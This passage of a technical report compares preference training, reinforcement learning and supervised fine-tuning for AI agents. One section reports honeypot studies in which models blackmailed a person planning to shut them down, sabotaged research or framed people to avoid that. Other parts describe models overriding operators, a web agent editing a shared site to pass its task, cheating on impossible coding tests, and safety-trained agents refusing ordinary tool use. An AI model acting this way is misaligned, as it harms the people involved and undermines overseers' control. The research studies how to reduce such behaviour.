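An action that differs from the expert's is also not always wrong. Suppose the expert identifies customers by name and postcode, while the agent asks for an email address. Both work, but the method treats the agent's choice as a mistake. The rule that drops states without disagreement makes this worse, because an agent that consistently prefers its own valid approach will produce a preference pair at that state in every round. This may be harmless in a shop with strict procedures, where the expert's way is often the only one permitted. It matters more for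 open-ended work such as research.

Agentic-DPO needs relatively little training time and expert data, however. On τ-bench with the larger model, each training step took 1.6 times as long as a step of supervised fine-tuning. A GRPO step took 13.6 times as long because the agent had to complete whole conversations first. On StableToolBench, the smaller model trained with Agentic-DPO on a quarter of the expert trajectories matched supervised fine-tuning on all of them with augmentation.

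### Pairs in the agent's own states

A developer can also compare single actions in states that the agent reached itself. In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) do this for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They line up a failed attempt with a successful one and find the first step where the actions differ even though the computer is in an equivalent state in both. They then form one preference pair in which the successful attempt's action at that step is the preferred one.

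They build another pair for the state just after the error. In the preferred response, the agent stops, notes that the screen isn't as expected and plans a remedy. In the rejected one, it carries on. For the refund agent, the preferred response would question the 34 days and the rejected one would refuse the refund. This gives the agent a good example of what to do after the error, which ETO's pairs lack. Their 32-billion-parameter agent completed 56.7% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, compared with 41.0% for the model it started from. That gain came from the whole training programme, which also included rejection sampling fine-tuning on tens of thousands of successful attempts.

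*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* gives a cleaner test. The method starts from an agent's failed attempts at research tasks. At each step, a stronger model proposes five alternative actions, and a judge scores them and the agent's original action. Where the original scores low and an alternative scores high, the agent takes the alternative and continues on its own. If it completes the task, the two actions become a preference pair, with the alternative preferred.

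All the agents below started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been fine-tuned with supervision. GAIA contains questions that take several steps and tools to answer, and XBench-DeepSearch tests difficult web searches. The table shows accuracy in per cent on about 100 questions from each benchmark.

| Further training | GAIA | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 23.0 |
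| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 34.9 | 20.0 |
| ETO | 38.9 | 22.0 |
| DPO on single steps, judge's scores only | 38.9 | 25.0 |
| DPO on verified steps | 49.5 | 29.0 |

Training on the verified pairs helped the agent answer 14 more GAIA questions correctly, compared with three more for ETO. This is the strongest result for preference training on agents' own mistakes, and it took only 671 pairs. Without the check that the agent could complete the task, the method produced 4,126 pairs and accuracy fell to 43.6%. With the check but without the judge, accuracy was 48.5%, so the judge mostly saves computation.

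The check is better at confirming the good action than the bad one. It shows that the agent can succeed after the alternative, but the agent failed only once after the original action and might have succeeded on another try. Rerunning the agent from the original action a few times would show whether that action caused the failure.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the comparison or the choice of states mattered more, because the table has no result for training on the verified alternatives with the ordinary supervised loss, which would be similar to DAgger. Replacing the agent's own failed actions with the expert's failed actions, while keeping the expert's successes, lowered accuracy from 49.5% to 46.6%. Using the agent's own actions for both the successes and the failures gave 42.7%. The agent's own mistakes seem to make somewhat better negatives, but good actions from a stronger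 model mattered more.

### DPO for research agents

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OffSeeker* that strong research agents don't need online reinforcement learning, in which the agent keeps searching the live web during training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 filtered trajectories from stronger models. The resulting agent attempted each of a set of research questions several times, and a language model scored every attempt for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. For each question, they paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave about 21,000 preference pairs in total.

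The table compares their agent with WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning. BrowseComp and its Chinese version test how well an agent can search for obscure facts, HLE contains very hard academic questions, and WebWalkerQA tests how well an agent can navigate websites.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, supervised fine-tuning | OffSeeker, then DPO | WebExplorer |
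|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| HLE | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score, by 2.2 points on average. The 2.1-point gain on HLE is interesting because most of the training concerned web searches, but it is small. OffSeeker and WebExplorer each lead on three benchmarks. They differ in training data as well as method, so the table can't show which method is better.

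Comparing each agent before and after its final stage of training is more informative. Reinforcement learning raised the scores of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, by 8.1 points on GAIA and 15.8 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp. With DeepDive, a 9-billion-parameter agent, reinforcement learning lowered the Chinese BrowseComp score by 0.6 points and raised the XBench-DeepSearch score by 3.0. So reinforcement learning isn't always necessary for a competitive agent, but it can improve scores much more than DPO did for OffSeeker.

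The preference pairs may explain why DPO added so little. They compare whole trajectories, so, as in ETO, they don't identify which steps made one attempt worse. A judge's score decides which attempt is better, and the lower-scoring one may even have reached the right answer. The other 8-billion-parameter agent gained 13.6 points on the same kind of GAIA questions with 671 verified pairs, while OffSeeker gained 3.9 points with 21,000 pairs. However, the other agent started from a much lower score and had more room to improve.

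Zhou and colleagues' case also rests on cost. In their trial of GRPO, 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They put the search fees for OffSeeker's training at zero, but this leaves out the searches needed to build the data. At $1 per thousand searches, the fees for their GRPO trial imply about seven searches per attempt. With four pairs per question, the 21,000 pairs required at least 21,000 attempts, which at the same rate would cost about $150. That is still far below the $2,900 or more they estimate for WebExplorer's full training run, and the developer can reuse the pairs without paying for the searches again.

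## Good conduct in situations outside the training data

So far, this report has judged agents only by whether they complete their tasks correctly. The refund agent can see each customer's order history, and the shop may have told it to keep refunds low. Suppose a customer who is owed a refund once bought something embarrassing. The agent could hint that this purchase might become public unless the customer drops the request. Demonstrations of ordinary refunds don't cover this case, and a developer can't list every such case in advance, so the agent's good conduct has to carry over from the situations it trained on to new ones.

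### Demonstrations of resisting temptation

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied this problem. They used three *honeypots*, test scenarios that give an agent a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the agent handles a fictional company's email and learns that the person about to shut the agent down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The other two tempt the agent to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. A shorter Anthropic post on the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 had chosen blackmail up to 96% of the time.

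The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests. They used rejection sampling fine-tuning, sampling the model's own responses and keeping about 10,000 in which it resisted the temptation to misbehave. This reduced its average rate of misconduct on the three tests only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then sampled responses to the same kind of scenario with an extra instruction in the prompt. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to respond this way without it. These responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, and training on them cut misconduct to about 3%.

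| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22 |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15 |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning, 30 million tokens | 3 |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning, 85 million tokens | 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, without the final rewrite | 19 |

Filtering by conduct has the same weakness as filtering refund decisions by outcome. A refund agent that never noticed a customer's embarrassing purchase passes the filter, and so does one that noticed it and decided that using it would be wrong. Only the second example gives the model a reason that also applies to other customers' secrets.

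The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasoning, though. The extra instruction could have changed what the agent did as well as how it explained itself. In one sample response, the agent also plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. Some of the ordinary responses gave ethical reasons too, so the difference was partly one of degree. The amount of data doesn't explain the gap, because Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset.

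### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The last two rows of the table come from a very different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice. The model has no tools and isn't itself under threat. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more widely without human approval, and asks what the new limit should be. The model declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests allowing automatic action only where it is easy to reverse.

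Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests. Claude drafted each response with the relevant principles in its prompt. It then reviewed the whole conversation against its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the response. Without this rewrite, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no further training.

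That result complicates the idea that reasons matter more than actions. The unrevised drafts presumably contained reasons too, since they were also advice about ethical dilemmas from a model told to follow the constitution. The quality of the reasoning seems to matter a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show which changes in the rewrite made the difference.

To measure conduct further from the training data, Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which tests for a broader range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypots. Training on honeypots, which resembled the original tests, had improved scores on those tests without a matching improvement elsewhere.

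Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

A near-perfect blackmail score therefore doesn't show that a model will behave well in other situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found newer models from several companies, including Anthropic, still overriding their operators or helping with wrongdoing in other simulated workplaces. They searched deliberately for such failures, so their results are weak evidence of how often these happen in ordinary use. Anthropic has also described harmful actions that later Claude models took in misconfigured security exercises. It considers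 these actions misaligned but narrow in scope.

The results are mixed evidence for the argument about preference training. Training on demonstrations of good conduct alone generalized poorly, even to scenarios that closely resembled the demonstrations. But supervised fine-tuning on better demonstrations remedied this without any preference pairs. Pairs might also have worked, perhaps with a reasoned refusal as the better response and blackmail as the worse one, but these experiments don't test that.

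### Preference training on chat

Claude had already been through preference-based training in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer trains a preference model on comparisons between responses, then uses its scores as the reward. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of their alignment training was RLHF on chat data that included no agentic tool use. That had been enough for models that people used mostly for conversation.

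Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have rewarded such conduct by accident, other training might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on what it had learned from pretraining text, including stories about dangerous AIs. They now think the gap was largely responsible, and they offer several pieces of evidence:

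- Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a smaller model. Misconduct fell only slightly and stopped improving early in the run.
- In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of its good conduct seems to have been tied to the character it played in training.
- Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat-based reinforcement learning made honeypot scores improve faster. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful.
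- The preference model was itself a poor judge of agents. When the researchers used its scores to select honeypot responses for supervised fine-tuning, the result was worse than the 15% they got from the language model judge.

A preference model trained largely on chat could not reliably recognise good conduct in an agent, so training on its scores could not have taught that conduct either. This finding in particular counts against the view that training on comparisons generalises to new situations where training on demonstrations doesn't. But the evidence points more clearly to a gap in the training data than to a fault in the method. Anthropic did not compare chat-based RLHF with an equal amount of RLHF on agent tasks, and none of this evidence concerns DPO.

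Researchers outside the large laboratories have found the same gap in other models. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first as plain chat and then with tools available. A program checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as placing an order without the required approval. The last column of the table covers only requests that the model had refused in chat.

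| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Refused in chat, but unsafe tool call (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B | 75.3 | 51.9 |
| Mistral, 7B | 43.5 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 76.0 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 63.3 | 13.2 |
| Command R, 7B | 66.7 | 9.8 |

Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The prompts in the tool setting also named specific tools to use, so the wording changed along with the setting. Gupta and colleagues tested finished models, so their result can't be traced to preference training or any other single training stage. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that tool use also weakens refusals in models that work with images, including proprietary ones.

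Training on text can sometimes reduce a model's harmful tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that in a third of the harmful tool calls it studied, the model wrote a refusal in the same turn as the call. In a small pilot, fine-tuning on written refusals, with no tool calls in the data, reduced harmful calls in three combinations of model and training recipe without reducing legitimate ones. A fourth model also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of legitimate calls fell to 80.7%. The pilot ran each combination only once.

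Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of safe conduct can make an agent worse at its tasks. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), this training made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model safer but cut its score on multi-turn tool use from 64% to 17%. The model had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls. A refund agent that avoids misusing customer records by never opening them can't issue refunds.

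### Principles taught through documents

Anthropic also tried teaching principles without demonstrating them in conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots. With a large enough collection of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, models that started with such training stayed ahead of models without it throughout later reinforcement learning.

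Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose well in fictional scenarios. The training improved answers to multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but made no significant difference on agent tests. A parallel run on documents about badly behaved AIs did about as well as the first on most chat tests. Unlike these documents, Anthropic's described Claude's character at length, which may partly explain the different results.

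In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models follow a stated principle that fine-tuning never demonstrates. Their models assign ships to trade routes under a charter with seven rules. The training documents covered all seven, but the later supervised examples demonstrated only five. On the other two, training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% for one model and from 26% to 37% for another. The gains shrank when the researchers also removed examples of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

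A few conflicting examples were enough to override the documents. When the supervised examples were consistent with both the charter and a policy of choosing the cheapest crew, a model trained on the charter followed it in 90% of cases where the two conflicted. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that followed the cheapest-crew policy instead cut this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before when asked about it in chat. A shop could likewise teach its agent the refund policy from a handbook and then undo the lesson with a few transcripts in which staff ignored it, and the agent would still describe the policy correctly when asked.

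### Rewarding good traits

Reinforcement learning can also teach broad good conduct. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI. They generated realistic conversations in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, to test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. In one, a director wants a cosmetic firmware update on 620 working robots before a visit in 50 minutes, and a good response limits any update to a few robots that are charging.

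These conversations made up 5% of the training mixture, and ordinary reinforcement learning data made up the rest. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the ordinary data. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores fell significantly on three benchmarks.

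A stricter test used only health conversations for the special 5%. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 benchmarks unrelated to health. Some of these benchmarks include impossible coding problems, which a model can pass only by cheating, and the score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The score on a general test of misaligned answers also improved, from 84.0% to 87.7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

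The gains depended on rewarding the traits, which improved seven of the ten benchmarks Jagadeesh and colleagues checked. When they used the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of the ten improved significantly. Greater caution explains some of the gains, since refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment benchmarks and from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday chats. But where neither model refused, the one trained on the traits still scored higher on 19 of 20 benchmarks.

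This training also carried over from conversations to agents. For example, it reduced deceptive tool use, although no one had trained the model on good conduct with tools. This result and those from Anthropic's advice dataset suggest that chat data can improve an agent's conduct if the conversations involve hard enough judgements. Ordinary chat training may have failed because its problems were too simple, such as plainly harmful requests that the model only had to refuse.

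The main experiments in OpenAI's study include no supervised fine-tuning on good responses to the same conversations. They show that rewarding these traits generalises better than more of the usual reinforcement learning, but not that it generalises better than demonstrations would. The helpfulness control doesn't fill this gap, because it changed the reward and never used good responses as targets. Demonstrations might do well here, since Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report similar effects from using their prompts in supervised fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's study also didn't test preference training on pairs.

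Each laboratory is reporting on its own models, partly with internal tests that outsiders can't run. There are many benchmarks, but they may be less independent of the training than they seem. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that tests of deception and of cheating at code may both depend on the tendency towards honesty that they rewarded. They regard this as part of their hypothesis, and it would be good if one tendency governed so much conduct. But unwanted habits can spread in the same way. In one case, training on long mathematical reasoning made a model more willing to answer harmful requests.

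### Pairs of safe and unsafe actions

A few studies train on preference pairs for safe conduct, mostly with robots and simulated bodies. In *SafeBranch* (2026), DPO on whole safe and unsafe trajectories barely improved the agents, even when both trajectories completed the task. Training on pairs that branched from the same state did improve them, which is consistent with the results for research agents trained on single verified steps.

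*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning and DPO on models that control a robot. Supervised fine-tuning used demonstrations of successful attempts, and DPO used preference pairs that contrasted a safe success with an unsafe one from the same starting position. The table shows the percentage of safe attempts.

| Training method | Safe attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, random successes | 84.0 |
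| Supervised fine-tuning, random safe successes | 86.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, focused on particular tasks | 88.0 |
| DPO, pairs sampled uniformly | 87.5 |
| DPO, pairs balanced across tasks, average of three runs | 90.8 |

DPO did best, but it beat the best supervised model by only about six attempts in 200. One of the three DPO runs reached 94.5%, while the other two averaged about 89%. Balancing the pairs across tasks also mattered, since DPO on uniformly sampled pairs did slightly worse than the best supervised model. The tests used new starting positions for the same ten tasks, so they don't show whether safe conduct learned from pairs would transfer to an unfamiliar situation.

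## When to choose preference training

A developer's options for improving an agent depend on what is available. Each method needs some mix of demonstrations, a way to score attempts, an agent that sometimes succeeds, and a safe place for the agent to act. Pairs are "refreshed" if the developer keeps replacing old ones with pairs made from the current model's new attempts.

| Method | Demonstrations | Judge or checker | Successful attempts by the agent | Safe environment |
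|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on more or better demonstrations | Essential | Useful as a filter | Not needed | Not needed |
| DPO on fixed pairs | Needed if the agent has no successes | Once, to label the pairs | Some, unless an expert supplies the better outputs | Only while collecting attempts |
| DPO on refreshed pairs | Usually some, to start | Throughout | Some at each refresh | At each refresh |
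| Online reinforcement learning | Usually some, to start | Throughout | Some in most batches | Throughout |

Training on fixed preference pairs has the fewest requirements when good expert transcripts already exist. Chen and Yuille's method, for example, uses such transcripts without a reward model or a practice environment.

A safe environment may need to be reset between attempts, because one agent's changes can affect others. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025), agents had administrator rights on a simulated workplace website. One agent had to order hardware through a catalogue, but instead edited the homepage to add a direct link to the order form, and the task counted as a success. The edit stayed in place, and other agents failed because the page had changed. A refund agent practising in a copy of the shop would need a fresh copy for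 each attempt.

### An invented example

All the figures in this example are made up. The refund agent has failed 100 tasks, and the developer runs it 16 times on each.

| Result | Tasks | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Some attempts succeed | 45 | Rejection sampling fine-tuning and preference pairs |
| No attempt succeeds | 35 | Demonstrations, hints or easier tasks |
| The agent fails only when tools have new names | 20 | Demonstrations with varied tool names |

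The 45 tasks with mixed results can supply preference pairs. A task with 3 successes and 13 failures could yield 39 pairs, though they would contain only three good examples. The developer should check that the successful attempts counted from the delivery date, and should compare DPO with rejection sampling fine-tuning on those attempts.

The agent failed all 16 attempts on 35 tasks, so those attempts provide no successes to pair with failures for preference training. GRPO would not help with these tasks either. But 16 failures don't prove that the agent can't solve a task. If its true success rate is 5%, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of including a success, and 64 attempts have a 96% chance. More sampling is therefore worth trying if attempts take little compute.

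If that fails, the agent needs outside help. Yu and colleagues describe methods that use supervised fine-tuning or distillation from several teachers for prompts where every attempt has failed, and reserve reinforcement learning for prompts the model can already solve. But a demonstrator has to be able to do the task. Vattikonda and colleagues report that their agents never solved 14 of 33 workplace tasks, and attribute this partly to the teacher model's limits.

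Training on easier tasks can also help, but how much depends on what the developer simplifies. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on text games with PPO. The untrained model succeeded 3% of the time on games with 8 rooms and 12 objects. Its success rate on these games rose to 27% after training on games with 2 rooms and 12 objects, and to 51% after training on games with 8 rooms and 3 objects. Training directly on the larger games also produced a 51% success rate.

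The developer already has good transcripts for the 20 tasks that the agent fails only when the tools have new names. A script can rename the tools in those transcripts to produce varied demonstrations with almost no extra work. Preference pairs that all use the old names would probably not fix this problem.

The developer could combine the new demonstrations in one supervised run and then sample all 100 tasks again. Suppose the agent now nearly always succeeds on 20 of the 45 mixed tasks and sometimes succeeds on 12 of the 35 it used to fail. The other 25 mixed tasks and these 12 make 37 tasks with useful contrasts. If the developer had built pairs before the supervised run, they would have missed those 12 tasks and built pairs for 20 that no longer need them.

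### Fixed pairs, refreshed pairs and GRPO

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of these options. The researchers trained Meta's instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and varied how often newly sampled responses replaced old ones. The model also generated the fixed pairs, but only before training began. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored the chat responses.

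The table shows accuracy on three mathematics tests and win rates on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. All figures are percentages.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 38.3 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 59.4 |
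| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 55.0 |

DPO on fixed preference pairs gained about half as much as DPO on pairs refreshed at every step. GRPO matched refreshed DPO on mathematics. It scored lower on AlpacaEval but higher on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, with the same judge. So refreshing the data as the model changed mattered much more here than the choice between DPO and GRPO.

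Refreshing the pairs every 100 steps was enough for mathematics, though it made chat training unstable. The mathematics result is encouraging for agents, whose attempts can be slow, because a developer can run many attempts in parallel between refreshes. But the experiment used one model and no tools, so it doesn't show how often an agent's pairs would need refreshing.

The gains were also limited to tasks similar to the training tasks. Refreshed DPO on chat alone lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, which is direct evidence that fresh preference pairs aren't enough to improve performance on a different kind of task.

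In a smaller experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, using every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one did about as well as picking one pair at random, so the developer in the refund example would gain little from using all 39 pairs. In another, adding a supervised term to the DPO loss brought no benefit. The chosen answers lost little probability in these runs, so the term had little to prevent.

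#### The role of the judge

The advantage of refreshed pairs may come partly from how they are labeled, not only from the fresh samples. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) point out that a separate preference model usually labels the new responses. They trained such a model on the same chat data as DPO, from the same starting checkpoint, and found that it judged responses more accurately than the policy's implicit reward did.

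Their method, DP3O, then uses the preference model's judgements without collecting new responses. It trains the policy on estimated probabilities instead of plain labels. If the preference model gives the chosen response a 70% chance of being better, the simplest version weights the pair by $0.7-\sigma(z)$, whereas ordinary DPO weights it by $1-\sigma(z)$. The DP3O weight therefore reaches zero when the policy also implies a 70% chance, and turns negative if the policy becomes more confident than that, reversing the update.

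The next table shows how a 2.8-billion-parameter model performed as the researchers flipped more of the preference labels. Each figure is the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the dataset's preferred responses.

| Labels flipped | DPO, fixed pairs | DP3O, fixed pairs | DPO, three rounds of new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
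| 45% | 37.6 | 39.9 | 11.3 |

With clean labels, DP3O closed about half the gap between fixed and refreshed pairs. It took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for ordinary DPO and 2.67 for the refreshed version. The judge therefore seems to matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Lanchantin and colleagues labelled their fixed and refreshed pairs the same way and refreshing still helped.

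Refreshing the preference data failed badly when 45% of the labels were flipped. A poor judge picks the best and worst responses from each new batch, so the policy trains on the judge's mistakes every round. Developers should fix an unreliable judge before refreshing the data.

### What would change the choice

A program can check a refund decision, but a person or a model has to judge whether the agent explained a refusal tactfully. Rewards that rely on a model can be much less effective. When Wang and Ammanabrolu trained an agent on software tasks with GRPO, rewarding the share of real tests passed raised success from 4% to 22%, while rewards based on tests written by GPT-4.1 raised it only to 9.3%. A reliable checker was not enough, though. Rewarding only a complete pass gave 4.2% because the agent almost never earned that reward, much as the refund agent never succeeds on its 35 hardest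 tasks.

Without a safe copy of the shop, the developer can't use online reinforcement learning or collect fresh trajectories. The developer could still use demonstrations, recorded attempts, or comparisons between an expert's actions and alternatives that are never executed.

The choice also depends on whether the agent can undo its mistakes. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave the same states to a 4-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO. The trained version chose the better action in only 42.8% of states in FrozenLake, a grid game, and 46.8% in a programming task. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. Most of the benefit of training came from recovering after errors, and that benefit shrank when the agent had few turns left.

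That is useful to a refund agent only if it can recount the days before sending the money. For a payment that can't be reversed, the developer should test the decision itself rather than rely on the share of tasks completed. This evidence concerns reinforcement learning, and Zhu and colleagues did not test whether DPO on single actions avoids the problem.

### How much supervised fine-tuning to do first

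The standard order is to train on demonstrations first and preferences second. The usual reason, given in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), is that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate an expert, and preference training then teaches it to tell better behaviour from worse.

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested this order directly for preference training by dividing a fixed number of training examples between supervised fine-tuning and DPO on four single-response tasks. With fewer than 1,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning alone did best. With more, the best results usually came from giving a larger share to preference pairs. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% used for supervised fine-tuning did as well as 20,000 with 75%.

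Skipping supervised fine-tuning entirely hurt results, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often answered without showing any steps, and DPO did not reliably teach it the required format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before DPO improved results on grade-school mathematics by 15–20%.

By this measure, the developer with 100 failed refund tasks should probably start with demonstrations. But the threshold of 1,000 may not apply to an agent that has already had supervised training, since a few hundred verified pairs were enough for one such research agent.

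Evidence on reinforcement learning also favours starting with some demonstrations. *BAGEN* (2026) reports on models trained to estimate how much of a budget an agent would need. Without supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning led these models to call every task impossible. Vattikonda and colleagues tested the order of the two methods on web agents, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 70-billion-parameter teacher. The table shows success rates in per cent on MiniWoB++, a set of short web tasks, and WorkArena, a set of longer workplace tasks.

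| Training | MiniWoB++, familiar tasks | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, familiar tasks | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| GRPO only | 43.5 | 43.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.2 | 56.7 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 67.2 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 28.8 |

Using both methods gave the best score in every column, though the gain of 2.4 points on new WorkArena tasks could easily be due to chance. On MiniWoB++, switching to GRPO early matched the best supervised result with about 55% of the computation, but switching immediately did less well.

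The best split between demonstrations and reinforcement learning is harder to determine. Wang and Ammanabrolu gave each mix the same budget, counting one demonstration as ten reinforcement learning attempts. With 60 demonstrations and 400 attempts, their agent solved 85% of familiar games and 59% of harder ones. With 100 demonstrations and no reinforcement learning, it solved 95% and 55%. With 80 demonstrations and 200 attempts, it solved only 35% of the harder games. These results look too erratic to support a precise ratio, although Wang and Ammanabrolu call the mix with 60 demonstrations the sweet spot. The agent trained without demonstrations clearly did worst, solving 54% of familiar games and 11% of harder ones.

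#### Too much of it

Supervised fine-tuning can also go on too long. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated Chu and colleagues' card game and started reinforcement learning from many different points in supervised training. With the Llama model, performance under the changed card values peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined, even as the loss on familiar hands kept falling. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost performance only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, and it never exceeded the earlier peak.

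Jin and colleagues attribute this range to the mix of rewards. Reinforcement learning worked when the model succeeded on roughly 40–80% of familiar hands, which left plenty of both successes and failures to compare. The checkpoint numbers apply only to this experiment, but the developer of the refund agent could track the success rate by sampling several attempts per task during supervised training.

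Yu and colleagues describe a related risk, that imitating demonstrations too closely removes the alternatives a model needs to explore later. Demonstrations from the wrong environment can also do harm. When Wang and Ammanabrolu fine-tuned a model on household tasks and then used reinforcement learning on text games, or the other way round, training quickly collapsed.

### Baselines weakened by software bugs

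Several research groups have tried to replace the two stages, supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, with one that mixes demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Many reported better results than with the standard order. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that much of this apparent advantage came from faulty supervised baselines.

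The main fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into small parts and adds up their gradients before updating the model. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed silently dropped the gradients from every part except the first. A second bug, in the program OpenRLHF, gave every part equal weight, so a part with 100 target tokens counted as much as one with 10,000.

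Fixing both bugs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score after supervised fine-tuning from 48.3 to 54.0, and the DeepSpeed fix alone raised it to 53.4. The problem with one rival's supervised baseline was instead a learning rate ten times lower than the others, and better settings raised that baseline from 48.3 to 53.8.

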